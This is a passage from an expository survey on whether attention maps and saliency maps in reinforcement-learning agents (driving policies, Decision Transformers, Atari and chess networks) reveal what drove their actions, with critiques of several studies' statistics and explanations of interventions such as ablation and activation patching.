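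In the published frames, one of the layer's two heads puts its weight on vehicles coming from the left, and the other on vehicles ahead and to the right. Both favour vehicles likely to collide with the agent, and the weight tends to grow as a vehicle comes closer. In one pair of frames, the agent waits while an approaching car's direction is still unclear. When the car begins to turn out of the way, the weight on it drops and the agent accelerates. This drop is better evidence that attention follows risk than the growth with proximity is, because the car is still nearby but no longer on a conflicting path.

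Leurent and Mercat chose these frames as illustrations and did not count how often the pattern held. They repeated the training with 120 random seeds, but did so to compare performance. Their last frame also shows that a large weight does not always mean danger, because attention settles on the agent's own car once the junction is clear. The weights must add up to 1, so they have to be assigned to something even when there is no hazard.

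*Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (2022) also used a similar attention layer in its policy network, partly for interpretability. In *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*, Dahra (2025) retrained the original agent as a four-week course project. Attention weight on other vehicles increased as they neared the intersection, while all four heads attended to the agent's own car at every step. Dahra suspected that the network computes something like a distance between vehicles, but noted that this was unverified. The evaluation covered only ten episodes.

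*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) deals more directly with constraints. Its agent crosses a 16-by-16 grid on which eight obstacles move at random, and must hit them fewer than ten times on the way to its destination. Because the agent sees only part of the grid, a Transformer gives it a memory of earlier steps. The paper plots the attention weights on the agent's actions in three situations. In one, the largest weights fell on "right", which would incur a constraint cost at once, "down", which led toward the destination, and "stay".

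The map highlighted the costly action, but it highlighted three of the agent's only five actions, including one to avoid and one to take. The Transformer's output also feeds both a network that predicts constraint violations and the networks that learn the policy. A large weight on "right" might serve either, and three example situations are too few to show which.

### Three agents with different rewards

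Benabdelouahad and colleagues went from single frames to measurements over whole drives. They compared three agents, called basic, minimal and complete, that share the encoder with 280 input tokens and differ in their reward. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, built the simulation framework and trained the basic and minimal agents. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete one themselves. As they print the three rewards, they are

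$$r_t^{\text{basic}} = -I_{\text{collision}}(t) - I_{\text{off-road}}(t) - I_{\text{red light}}(t)$$

$$r_t^{\text{minimal}} = r_t^{\text{basic}} - 0.2\, I_{\text{off-route}}(t) + 0.2\, I_{\text{progress}}(t)$$

$$r_t^{\text{complete}} = r_t^{\text{minimal}} + 0.2\, I_{\text{comfort}}(t) - 0.1\, I_{\text{speeding}}(t) - 0.2 \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TTC}(t)}{1.5}\right)$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the event occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The minimal reward adds an incentive to follow the route, and the complete one adds terms for comfort, speed and time-to-collision.

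The test scenarios come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The complete and minimal agents drove the same 50 scenarios, each for up to 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. The other road users follow their recorded paths and do not react to the agent. Charraut and colleagues point out that an agent driving more slowly than the recorded human may therefore be hit from behind, so the simulator creates some of the danger in these drives.

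The risk score of Benabdelouahad and colleagues, based on the shortest time-to-collision in the scene, is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathrm{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\min_j \mathrm{TTC}(j)}{3},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The study treats scores below 0.2 as calm (no collision due within 2.4 seconds) and scores above 0.7 as high risk (a collision due in less than 0.9 seconds).

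The risk score may mishandle direction. The paper gives the closing speed as $(v_{\text{ego}} - v_j)\cos(\Delta\theta_j)$, where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the agent's speed and $v_j$ that of the other car. If $\Delta\theta_j$ is the difference between their headings, as the notation suggests, the closing speed is zero for a car crossing at a right angle and for an oncoming car travelling at the agent's own speed. Either could be about to hit the agent while the risk score was 0. The code may handle these cases better than the printed formula, but if it doesn't, the score mostly registers cars moving in roughly the same direction as the agent.

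To measure attention, Benabdelouahad and colleagues recomputed the weights in the first attention layer, where sixteen learned queries attend to all 280 tokens. They averaged the weights over heads and queries, then summed them within five categories: the agent's own car, other road users, road points, traffic lights and route points. Each step of a drive yields five shares that add up to 1.

Averaging over heads would have hidden the specialisation that Leurent and Mercat saw. The category for other road users also covers up to eight of them at once, so when its share rises, the extra weight may have gone to the car that is about to collide with the agent or to a different one. The published shares therefore show whether attention moves toward traffic as risk rises, but not whether it moves toward the hazard.

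### Why pooling the drives misleads

The study measures the link between risk and attention with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is +1 if riskier moments always have more attention and −1 if they always have less. Computing a single correlation over the moments from all drives can be misleading. In a small invented example, drive A is a quiet street with little else to attend to, and drive B is a busy junction where road points and traffic lights take most of the attention.

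| Drive | Risk | Attention to road users | Rank of risk | Rank of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.12 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.14 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.04 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.06 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.08 | 6 | 3 |

Within each drive, attention rises every time risk rises, so each correlation is +1. In the pile of six moments, the two ranks always differ by 3. With $d$ for that difference and $n$ for the number of moments, the pooled correlation is

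$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 54}{6 \times 35} \approx -0.54$$

The pooled figure has the wrong sign because drive B has higher risk and less attention to road users throughout. This difference between the drives outweighs the trend within each drive.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore compute one correlation per drive and average the results with the Fisher z-transform. A plain average would treat the step from 0.8 to 0.9 as equal to the step from 0 to 0.1, although correlations are squeezed together near 1 and the first step is the bigger change. The transform stretches the scale before averaging and then converts the average back:

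$$z_i = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of drives. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.203 and 1.099. Their average is 0.651, which converts back to 0.57, while the plain average of the two correlations is 0.50. A perfect correlation has an infinite $z$, so the two drives in the table can't be averaged this way. Values just below 1 have a large effect on the average. For example, nine drives with a correlation of 0 and one with 0.99 average 0.26.

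For the complete agent, the correlation between risk and attention to road users was +0.088 when all 3,676 steps were pooled. The average correlation within drives was +0.291 (95 per cent confidence interval +0.125 to +0.442), leaving out 19 of the 50 drives because their risk hardly varied. This exclusion is reasonable because it depends only on risk, so it can't favour drives where attention rose with risk. But the pooled figure includes those 19 drives, so the gap between the two correlations is not due to pooling alone. A cleaner comparison would pool only the other 31 drives.

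The average within drives shows whether attention rises as a given drive becomes more dangerous, but judging from a single attention reading whether the car is in danger depends on the pooled relationship. In the invented example, a reading of 0.14 comes from a fairly safe moment and a reading of 0.08 from the most dangerous one, so no single alarm threshold would work for both drives.

### How closely attention follows risk

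The positive average correlation is the study's most solid result. Its confidence interval is about four times as wide as random variation between steps would make it, which suggests that the width mainly reflects real differences between drives. With 31 drives, an interval this wide implies that about two thirds of the individual correlations lie between roughly −0.2 and +0.65. The paper reports negative correlations in five drives, although it gives the total as 28 in that passage and 31 elsewhere.

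In a drive with the average correlation of +0.291, risk accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the attention ranks. The weight on road points tended to fall as risk rose, but the interval for that correlation, from −0.287 to −0.003, barely excludes zero. The agent spread its attention slightly more evenly over the five categories in dangerous phases than in calm ones, because some weight moved from the largest category to a much smaller one.

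The study also reports that 81 per cent of the individual correlations are statistically significant. This figure is much less reliable, because a car's position and speed barely change in the tenth of a second between steps, so successive steps are not independent observations. With 80 independent observations, a rank correlation above about 0.22 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the 80 steps hold only as much information as ten independent ones, the threshold is about 0.65.

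Benabdelouahad and colleagues checked whether attention rises only because more road users are nearby when risk is high. Controlling for the number of road users lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.247. They didn't control for distance, which could matter more. A car that comes closer usually has a shorter time-to-collision, and a network might give close objects more weight whether or not they are on a collision course. Cases like Leurent and Mercat's turning car, where the conflict disappears while the car is still close, could help distinguish the effect of risk from that of distance.

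Another headline figure is a 77 per cent rise in attention to road users, from 3.9 per cent of the total at low risk to 6.8 per cent at high risk. It comes from 16 drives that the researchers selected because the correlation between risk and attention exceeded 0.3 in each. Selecting drives this way almost guaranteed a rise. Similarly, if you toss fifty fair coins ten times each and keep those that came up heads at least six times, you will have about 19 coins averaging 6.6 heads, although none of them is biased. The p-value for the rise, about $10^{-23}$, does not correct for this selection or for the dependence between steps.

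Even in those 16 drives, other road users received little weight. They supply 40 of the 280 tokens, or 14 per cent of the input, so their 6.8 per cent of attention at high risk is less than half of an equal share. Some of the 40 slots may have been empty, which would lower the figure. The paper's illustrated example, scenario 002, isn't typical. Each road-user token there receives five to eight times the weight of a road token in dangerous phases, but the complete agent already gave other road users 14.4 per cent of its attention in that scenario when there was no threat, far above its average.

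Traffic lights deserve more study. They received about a fifth of the complete agent's attention, calculated by subtracting the shares of the other four categories. That is nearly four times what other road users received. All three rewards penalise running a red light, so the lights are the closest thing to a constraint in this input. The risk score measures only the time to a collision, so it doesn't account for them, and the study didn't compare attention to red lights with attention to green ones.

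### What the reward changed

The reward seems to have affected attention more than momentary risk did. The minimal agent, which earns reward for following its route, gave 33.5 per cent of its attention to the route points. The complete agent gave them 16.4 per cent, and the basic agent, which has no reward for navigation, gave them 7.1 per cent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that an agent attends to what its reward makes relevant, and that the time-to-collision penalty drew some of the attention away from the route. They propose using attention to check a reward function.

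The first part is plausible, but the figure of 7.1 per cent is weak evidence. The basic agent drove only three scenarios, 157 steps in all, although the paper's introduction mentions 50 scenarios for each agent. It crashed in two of the three, which is unusual for an agent with about 97 per cent accuracy on the full validation set. The sample of scenarios also affects how attention is distributed. Road points received 63.2 per cent of the basic agent's attention, 52.1 per cent of the complete agent's and 42.7 per cent of the minimal agent's. On scenario 002, which all three drove, the shares were 47.6, 41.9 and 40.2 per cent, in the same order but much closer together. The route points are only 10 of 280 tokens, so 7.1 per cent is still twice an equal share, even though the basic agent has no reward for using them.

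The halving from 33.5 to 16.4 per cent was measured over 50 drives by each agent, but the agents may differ in more ways than the paper's formulas show. Charraut and colleagues give the penalty for leaving the route a weight of 0.6, while Benabdelouahad and colleagues give it 0.2. If the minimal agent was trained with the larger weight, the complete agent's penalty was only a third as large, which could by itself explain why it gave less attention to the route. The complete reward also adds comfort and speed terms to the time-to-collision penalty, so even with equal weights the effect couldn't be attributed to that penalty alone.

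The attention comparison also uses only one trained network per reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that the reward must cause the difference in attention, because the agents share an architecture, training data and the seed that sets their initial weights. But even with a shared seed, the agents gather different experience as soon as their rewards lead to different actions. Two networks trained with the same reward might also differ in their attention, and nobody measured by how much. The paper's accuracy figures average three training runs per reward, so the networks for such a comparison should exist.

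The study's most interesting claim is that the time-to-collision penalty leaves behind a "surveillance habit". It reports that the complete agent's attention to other road users in calm phases averaged 151 per cent higher than the minimal agent's. This average covers only the 16 scenarios in which the complete agent had the higher attention, out of 26 with enough calm steps to compare. In the other ten, the gap was absent or reversed. If the agents did not differ, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about one time in three.

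Expressing the gap as a percentage also exaggerates it. In scenario 016, the complete agent gave other road users 4.2 per cent of its attention and the minimal agent 0.6 per cent, a gap of 564 per cent. Without that scenario, the average gap would drop from 151 to about 123 per cent. The comparison over all 50 scenarios and all levels of risk is a better indication. There, the complete agent gave other road users 5.6 per cent of its attention and the minimal agent 4.2 per cent, so there may well be a small difference in the expected direction.

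Higher attention in calm phases could be part of a forecast rather than a habit. The penalty applies only when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, but the agents learn to maximise future reward, so they benefit from noticing a car before the penalty begins. Either way, the attention did not prevent the complete agent from ending 8 of the 50 test drives early, through collisions or by leaving the road. The minimal agent ended none early, although both agents have an accuracy of around 97 per cent over the full validation set.

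The paper acknowledges that the agents also drive differently and so encounter different situations within the same scenario, which complicates comparing them. This problem doesn't affect the gap at the first step, because the simulator replays the recorded first second of each scenario before handing over control, so both agents should then be receiving the same input. The paper reports that the gap is present from that step and plots it for three scenarios. Comparing the agents at that step in all 50 scenarios, or running both networks on the same recorded drives, would show whether they attend differently to the same scene.

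The same difficulty affects the reversals, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues call their most striking evidence. They selected 16 drives in which the complete agent had a strong positive correlation, and in five of these the minimal agent's correlation was negative. In scenario 023, the values were +0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal agent. They suggest that the minimal agent attends to the road to plan its way out, whereas the complete agent attends to the traffic. This could be right, but in one of the five pairs (+0.62 and −0.08) the minimal agent's correlation is close to zero. The paper also describes the two agents' inputs as identical in these cases, although they were identical only until the cars took different paths.

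Scenario 002 has the highest correlation in the study, +0.99 for the basic agent, compared with +0.77 for each of the other two. The basic agent's drive ended early, after 39 steps. When a car heads steadily into a collision, risk climbs almost continuously, and anything else that climbs throughout the drive will correlate with it almost perfectly. A long drive in which danger comes and goes is a much harder test. The complete agent's eight failed drives may have similarly high correlations, and the Fisher average gives such values extra influence. The study doesn't report the complete agent's average without those drives.

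Nor did the study change anything inside the agents or in the scenes, so it can't show what attention contributed to braking or steering.

### Same images, many agents

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of reward using a simpler task and better controls. They measured attention with relevance maps rather than attention weights. A relevance map distributes the network's output backward, layer by layer, to the pixels of the input image. Each pixel's share estimates how much it contributed to the output. This method also works for networks without attention layers.

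Researchers trained agents on versions of the video game Pong that look almost the same but reward different things. In one version a second ball is worth nothing, while in another, hitting it earns reward. They trained 50 agents per version and measured them all on the same set of images. The relevance profiles of the two groups separated almost completely, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Because the images were the same for every agent, different trajectories can't explain the result, and with 50 agents per version, a fluke in one training run is unlikely to explain it.

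Beylier and colleagues also checked behaviour in 100 trials for each of 20 agents per version, in which the paddle could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference. In a second game, Breakout, agents trained with two of the four learning algorithms had about 60 per cent of their relevance on the bricks, and their scores collapsed when the bricks changed colour. Agents trained with the other two had about 20 per cent there, and the colour change barely affected their play.

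The study also followed the Breakout and Pong agents through training. In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle before the scores improved noticeably. In Pong, relevance on the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the time performance rose. The study examined the three driving agents only after training, so it isn't known whether relevance moved to other cars before the complete agent learned to avoid them.

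The Pong agents with the worthless second ball always assigned it some relevance, and in the trials they sometimes chose it over the ball that earned them points. Reward can therefore shape what an agent responds to without eliminating its responses to objects that earn nothing, so attention to an object is poor evidence that the reward depends on it.

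## When is an attention map evidence of what drove an action?

A policy's attention to a car may rise as the car comes closer without contributing to the braking that follows. Whether it contributes depends on what the attention layer adds to the score for each action, which an attention map doesn't show.

Suppose a policy computes a score for each possible action and takes the action with the highest one. At one moment, a head gives a cost token a weight of 0.8 and an obstacle token a weight of 0.2. Per unit of weight, the cost token's value vector adds 0.05 to the score for braking, and the obstacle's adds 2.0. Their contributions are

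$$0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.40$$

The obstacle contributes ten times as much to the braking as the budget does, but gets only a quarter as much attention weight. Someone who looked only at the attention map would think the car was braking to protect its budget.

To write this in general, let $\alpha_j$ be the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector. The matrix $W_O$ converts the head's output for the residual stream, and $u$ is the direction in that stream that raises the braking score. If nothing later in the network alters the result, the head contributes

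$$\sum_j \alpha_j \,(u \cdot W_O v_j)$$

The map plots $\alpha_j$ and omits the term in brackets, which can be large, tiny or negative.

Even a token's full contribution differs from the effect of removing it, because the attention weights must add up to 1. Removing the obstacle token shifts all the weight to the cost token and lowers the braking score from 0.44 to 0.05. Removing the cost token instead shifts all the weight to the obstacle token and raises the score to 2.0. The cost token's presence therefore lowered the braking score, even though its own contribution was slightly positive.

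A policy could use its budget in this way. Suppose a stricter budget changes the cost token's key so that its attention weight drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The braking score becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 2.0, or about 1.03, more than twice what it was. The stricter budget makes the car brake harder, even though the map shows less attention to the budget.

### What happens outside the map

Information also moves between tokens before the last layer. Suppose that in the first layer, a road-point token attends to a pedestrian token with weight 0.7. In the second layer, the position the network reads its action from attends to that road point with weight 0.6 and to the pedestrian with weight 0. The second layer's map shows attention to an empty stretch of road, even though information about the pedestrian has reached the action through that road point. Multiplying the weights along this path (0.7 × 0.6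 = 0.42) reveals the connection but still ignores the value vectors.

The residual connection carries each token's own vector forward without attention. A Decision Transformer predicts its action at the state token, so anything in the current state can influence the action through this connection without appearing on an attention map.

A head with nothing useful to add can also put most of its weight on a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the output. A weight of 0.95 on a token that adds 0.01 per unit of weight contributes less than 0.01. This may be happening when Leurent and Mercat's agent attends to its own car at a clear junction, although they did not report what that car's value vector added.

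These points also weaken the explanation in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* that target returns have little influence because return tokens get little attention. A small attention weight on a token with a large value vector would be enough to change the policy's action.

### The dispute of 2019

Language researchers had already argued about this. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied mostly recurrent networks with an attention layer, trained to classify texts or answer questions about them. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the words with large weights should also matter by other measures, such as how much deleting a word changes the prediction. The attention weights mostly agreed only weakly with these measures. Jain and Wallace then held the rest of the network fixed and searched, text by text, for very different attention weights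 that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found some.

Jain and Wallace conceded that their other measures of importance were not ground truth either. They also accepted that finding a second attention map doesn't prove the first one meaningless, since a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its others, so it might never produce weights that were inserted by hand. They therefore trained new networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. They also tested whether each task needed attention by making all the weights equal. On some datasets accuracy hardly changed, so an alternative map proves nothing there, because attention contributed little to the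 predictions.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original network's weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. This model generally did better with the borrowed weights than with weights it learned itself, and worse with weights from the adversarial networks. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversarial networks exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who expects attention to give the only true explanation of a prediction.

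The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both reject the idea that an attention map is automatically the reason for a prediction, and they differ mainly on whether an explanation has to be the only one. We need that stricter standard to establish which constraint drove an agent, because two plausible maps, one centred on the budget and one on the obstacle, would support different conclusions about whether the agent respects its limit.

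### Moving the tunnel and the enemies

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested the saliency maps that researchers had been using to explain game-playing agents. These maps mark the parts of an image to which the network's output is sensitive. The agents learned by reinforcement learning and had convolutional networks without attention layers, so the results are about explaining agents with heatmaps, not about attention itself.

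In Breakout, an agent uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good player opens a tunnel at one side so that the ball can get behind the wall. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it grew weaker as the bricks moved left and stronger as they moved right, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

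The second game was Amidar, a maze game with enemies, where the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers changed only the number on the screen, by freezing it, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero at intervals, or replacing it with random values. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but saliency on the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly identified the score as something that affected the agent, but did not show when a false score would lead to the agent's death.

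In their last experiment, the researchers tested whether saliency was related to hazards. While watching Amidar, they had the impression that enemies near the player were more salient, as might be expected if the agent looked out for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship was weak and differed from enemy to enemy. One enemy became somewhat more salient as it came closer (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency), while another showed a slight tendency the other way. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04. People who know what is dangerous to an agent can easily interpret its heatmaps as showing that it responds to that danger.

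Atrey and colleagues found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of the nine based on attention maps did.

### What maps of Decision Transformers have shown

The best-known attention map of a Decision Transformer comes from the original 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. They trained the model on random walks in a grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, crosses an empty second room, and earns a reward at a door in the third only if it has the key. The published map overlays the attention from every step of one successful episode. The weights concentrate near the moments when the agent picks up the key and reaches the door. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned to associate those events with reward.

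That interpretation may be right, but the map came from a variant modified to predict returns as well as actions. It may therefore show what the network needs to predict returns rather than to choose actions. The paper shows one such episode and reports no intervention on the attention. A test of the interpretation would have been to replace the key pick-up in the history with an ordinary step and check whether the predicted return and the next action changed.

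Maps from simulated walking robots look quite different. Ghanem, Ciblat and Ghogho (2023), in *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a Decision Transformer for a two-legged walker gave similar weights to all tokens of the same type, and that its layers had learned similar patterns. They suggest this happens because all tokens of one type pass through the same input projection, so tokens with similar contents get similar queries and keys, and because training only on the next action does little to make the network distinguish them. If cost tokens behave the same way, we can't use a map of them to tell which step's budget the policy relied on.

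Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, went further and called the pattern an artefact. They trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, with a context of 20 time steps. In the first layer, nearly every token attended to all the tokens before it, so the map filled a triangle. But the task is a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Kim and colleagues therefore trained another version, in which the attention weights were free parameters instead of products of queries and keys. Its map was a narrow band around the most recent steps, and it performed far better.

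This shows that the task doesn't require attention to the distant past, so the triangle doesn't prove that hopping depends on long memory. But it doesn't show that the original network ignored the distant tokens. The second version is a different network, with one fixed set of weights for all inputs, so we can't infer from it what the original computed. The Markov argument covers how the robot moves, not how someone recorded the data, and older actions may still reveal which recorded policy the network is imitating. Kim and colleagues report that simply shortening the original network's history made it perform worse, which suggests that the older tokens had some use, at least during training.

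### When a policy barely needs its attention

Lawson and Qureshi (2023), in *Merging Decision Transformers*, ran the check that Wiegreffe and Pinter had recommended for text. They trained small Decision Transformers (three layers, one head per layer) on recordings of three simulated robots, then copied all the attention parameters from one robot's network into another's. Copying between the cheetah and the walker did not reduce return, but copying between either of them and the hopper reduced it.

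Lawson and Qureshi tested whether the networks had learned the same attention for different bodies by replacing the attention parameters with random ones. They also removed attention altogether, so that information passed only through the skip path. On the scale below, an expert scores 100. "Medium" recordings come from a mediocre policy, and the mixed set combines medium and expert recordings.

| Training data | Robot | Intact | Attention removed |
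|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Cheetah | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Expert | Walker | 109.4 | 109.8 |
| Expert | Hopper | 108.8 | 68.8 |
| Medium | Cheetah | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| Medium | Walker | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Medium | Hopper | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| Mixed | Cheetah | 88.6 | 41.5 |
| Mixed | Walker | 109.4 | 86.9 |
| Mixed | Hopper | 108.3 | 74.1 |

For the cheetah and the walker trained on expert data, attention made no difference to the return, which is why the swap worked. Even a tidy attention map of these networks would show a component the policy could do without.

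The mixed data are more useful for studying targets and limits. Without attention, the position that predicts the action has no access to the return token. That hardly matters when all the returns are similar, as in the traffic study's expert recordings, but the token is informative when the data are mixed. The cheetah's score fell to 41.5, close to the 40.4 of the network trained on medium data alone, as we would expect if the network no longer had the signal requesting expert behaviour. The walker's score fell much less, so this may not be the whole explanation.

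Budgets should work similarly. If a Constrained Decision Transformer responds to its cost token at all, some head must be carrying the budget to the position where the action is predicted. Attention can therefore still matter for constraint signals, although the robot results make it unsafe to assume that a given policy needs its attention. Those results also don't extend to every task. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on Atari games with only the current step in view, the Breakout score dropped from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5.

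### Tests that change something

The simplest intervention changes only the input, such as the budget token or the presence of a pedestrian. If the action scores change, the policy responds to that input, but the test doesn't identify which part of the network is responsible. The edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting the player to a new position. An edit can also produce an input that never occurs, such as a remaining budget that doesn't match the costs already incurred. The network's response to such an input may tell us little about its normal behaviour.

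Attention knockout tests whether information reaches the action through a particular connection. The researcher runs the policy normally, runs it again with the weight from the action position to the pedestrian set to zero, and repeats the procedure on an irrelevant token as a control. If only the first knockout stops the braking, the information was flowing along that connection. If the policy still brakes, the information may have reached the action through a third position, so blocking the direct connection doesn't rule out its influence. The result also depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled, so researchers who use different conventions could report opposite effects for the same token. In the example at the start of this section, knocking out the cost token lowers the braking score from 0.44 to 0.40 if the obstacle keeps its weight of 0.2, but raises it to 2.0 if the weights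 are rescaled to add up to 1.

Head ablation removes everything that one head contributes, but it is hard to choose what to put in its place. Later layers learned to work with the head's usual outputs, so if these lie between 5 and 7, zero is an extreme value rather than an absence. The average can be just as unusual. If a head produces +3 for an obstacle on the left and −3 for one on the right, the network may never have encountered the average of 0. Partly for this reason, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to substitute the head's output from a real second input.

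Ablation can also mislead because other heads may take over from the disabled one. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues found that some heads in the language model GPT-2 Small copy a name into the answer, and that backup heads did more of this copying once the researchers disabled the first ones. A driving policy might have two heads that can each signal that a pedestrian is present. Ablating either one would leave the braking unchanged, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating groups of heads guards against this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of heads.

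Activation patching, which Huang and Chang used on their shape-counting network, extends the substitution that Conmy and colleagues recommend to any component. Copying an activation from the run without a pedestrian into the run with one tests whether braking depends on what that activation contains. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is enough to cause braking. The results can differ, for example, when two positions hold the same warning, because neither position is necessary but either may be sufficient.

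Patching results depend on which two runs are compared. If the scenes differ in several ways, patching will pick up all of those differences. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important connections in Transformers and found their results very sensitive to the choice of corrupted input. On two tiny networks whose correct circuits were known in advance, their method did poorly with the standard corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it inserted zeros instead, even though zeros are a less natural replacement.

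Attributing an action score to a policy's components takes less computation than intervening on them. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can split the final score for braking into one amount per head, feed-forward network and input token. Unlike attention maps, these amounts take the value vectors into account, and in a fully linear network they add up exactly to the score. Real policies usually have nonlinear steps, which make the split approximate. The split also counts only each component's direct contribution, so a head that works by triggering a later feed-forward network gets no credit for what that network adds.

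### A grid-world agent, taken apart

These methods are easiest to follow in a very small policy. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a Decision Transformer to cross a grid to a green square while obstacles move randomly. Walking into a wall or an obstacle incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. The training episodes came from another agent as it learned by reinforcement learning. The network has one layer and two heads, and it takes only the current target return and state as input.

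With a target of 0.9, the agent heads for the goal and avoids walls and obstacles. With a target of −1, it avoids the goal and walls but not obstacles. The target switches obstacle avoidance on and off, so this agent is a rough stand-in for one whose caution depends on an input.

Ablation showed that some of these behaviours depended on different parts of the model. At a target of 0.9, removing head 1 made the agent walk into obstacles. At a target of −1, removing head 0 let the agent enter the goal from above, which it otherwise avoided doing. Avoiding entry from the left depended on the feed-forward network instead, so more than one mechanism kept the agent out of the goal.

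Attention in head 1 shifts between the target return and the state, much as it does between the cost token and the obstacle. When the square in front of the agent is empty, the head can attend to the target return, which encourages forward movement. When something is in the way, the head attends more to the state and less to the return. It then adds a vector that lowers the score for moving forward, and the return contributes less encouragement. The feed-forward network amplifies the result. An attention map would show the shift in attention, but not that attending to the state inhibits movement, which is an effect of the value vectors.

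Walls carry the same penalty as obstacles, and the agent avoids them by another route. The environment describes each square with code numbers for its object type and colour. For the square directly ahead, Bloom found that the network's input layer multiplies the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742 when it contributes to the preference for moving forward over turning right. A wall has object number 2 and colour number 5, and an obstacle has 6 and 2:

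$$\text{wall: } 0.27 \times 2 - 0.742 \times 5 = -3.17$$

$$\text{obstacle: } 0.27 \times 6 - 0.742 \times 2 = 0.14$$

This contribution goes through the skip path. Before any attention is applied, a wall ahead strongly discourages forward movement, while an obstacle very slightly encourages it, so the attention heads have to supply the discouragement for obstacles. Two rules with identical penalties thus ended up in different parts of the network, apparently because of how the colours were numbered. A search of the attention maps for the wall rule could therefore have missed it.

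Joseph Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The calculation covers one square of a 7-by-7 view, and other squares contribute too. The network also omits the usual normalisation steps to make analysis easier, and its training settings were chosen to make it as interpretable as possible. It is unknown how cleanly the behaviours would separate in a policy with several layers and a long history.

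### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger network more carefully. They asked whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, considers future moves. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they studied the policy network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. It learned by supervised training on games that an earlier version had produced with the help of search. It has 15 layers with 24 heads each and treats every square of the board as a token.

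The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker network could not. Simple rules of thumb might be enough for the puzzles the weaker network could solve. In each remaining puzzle, the best line includes at least three moves: Leela's own, the opponent's reply and Leela's next. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should influence its choice of the first.

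For patching, they needed a second board for each puzzle. They made many small random changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that changed Leela's preferred move a lot but barely affected the weaker network's output. Patching between such boards isolates information that Leela uses and the weaker network doesn't. They also used a version of Leela fine-tuned to take only the current board as input. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that this version makes the altered boards simpler to generate and plays about as well as the original.

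The same method might isolate a constraint signal. A researcher could train one driving policy with a cost token and another on the same data without the token, then keep the changes that alter the first policy's action but barely affect the second's.

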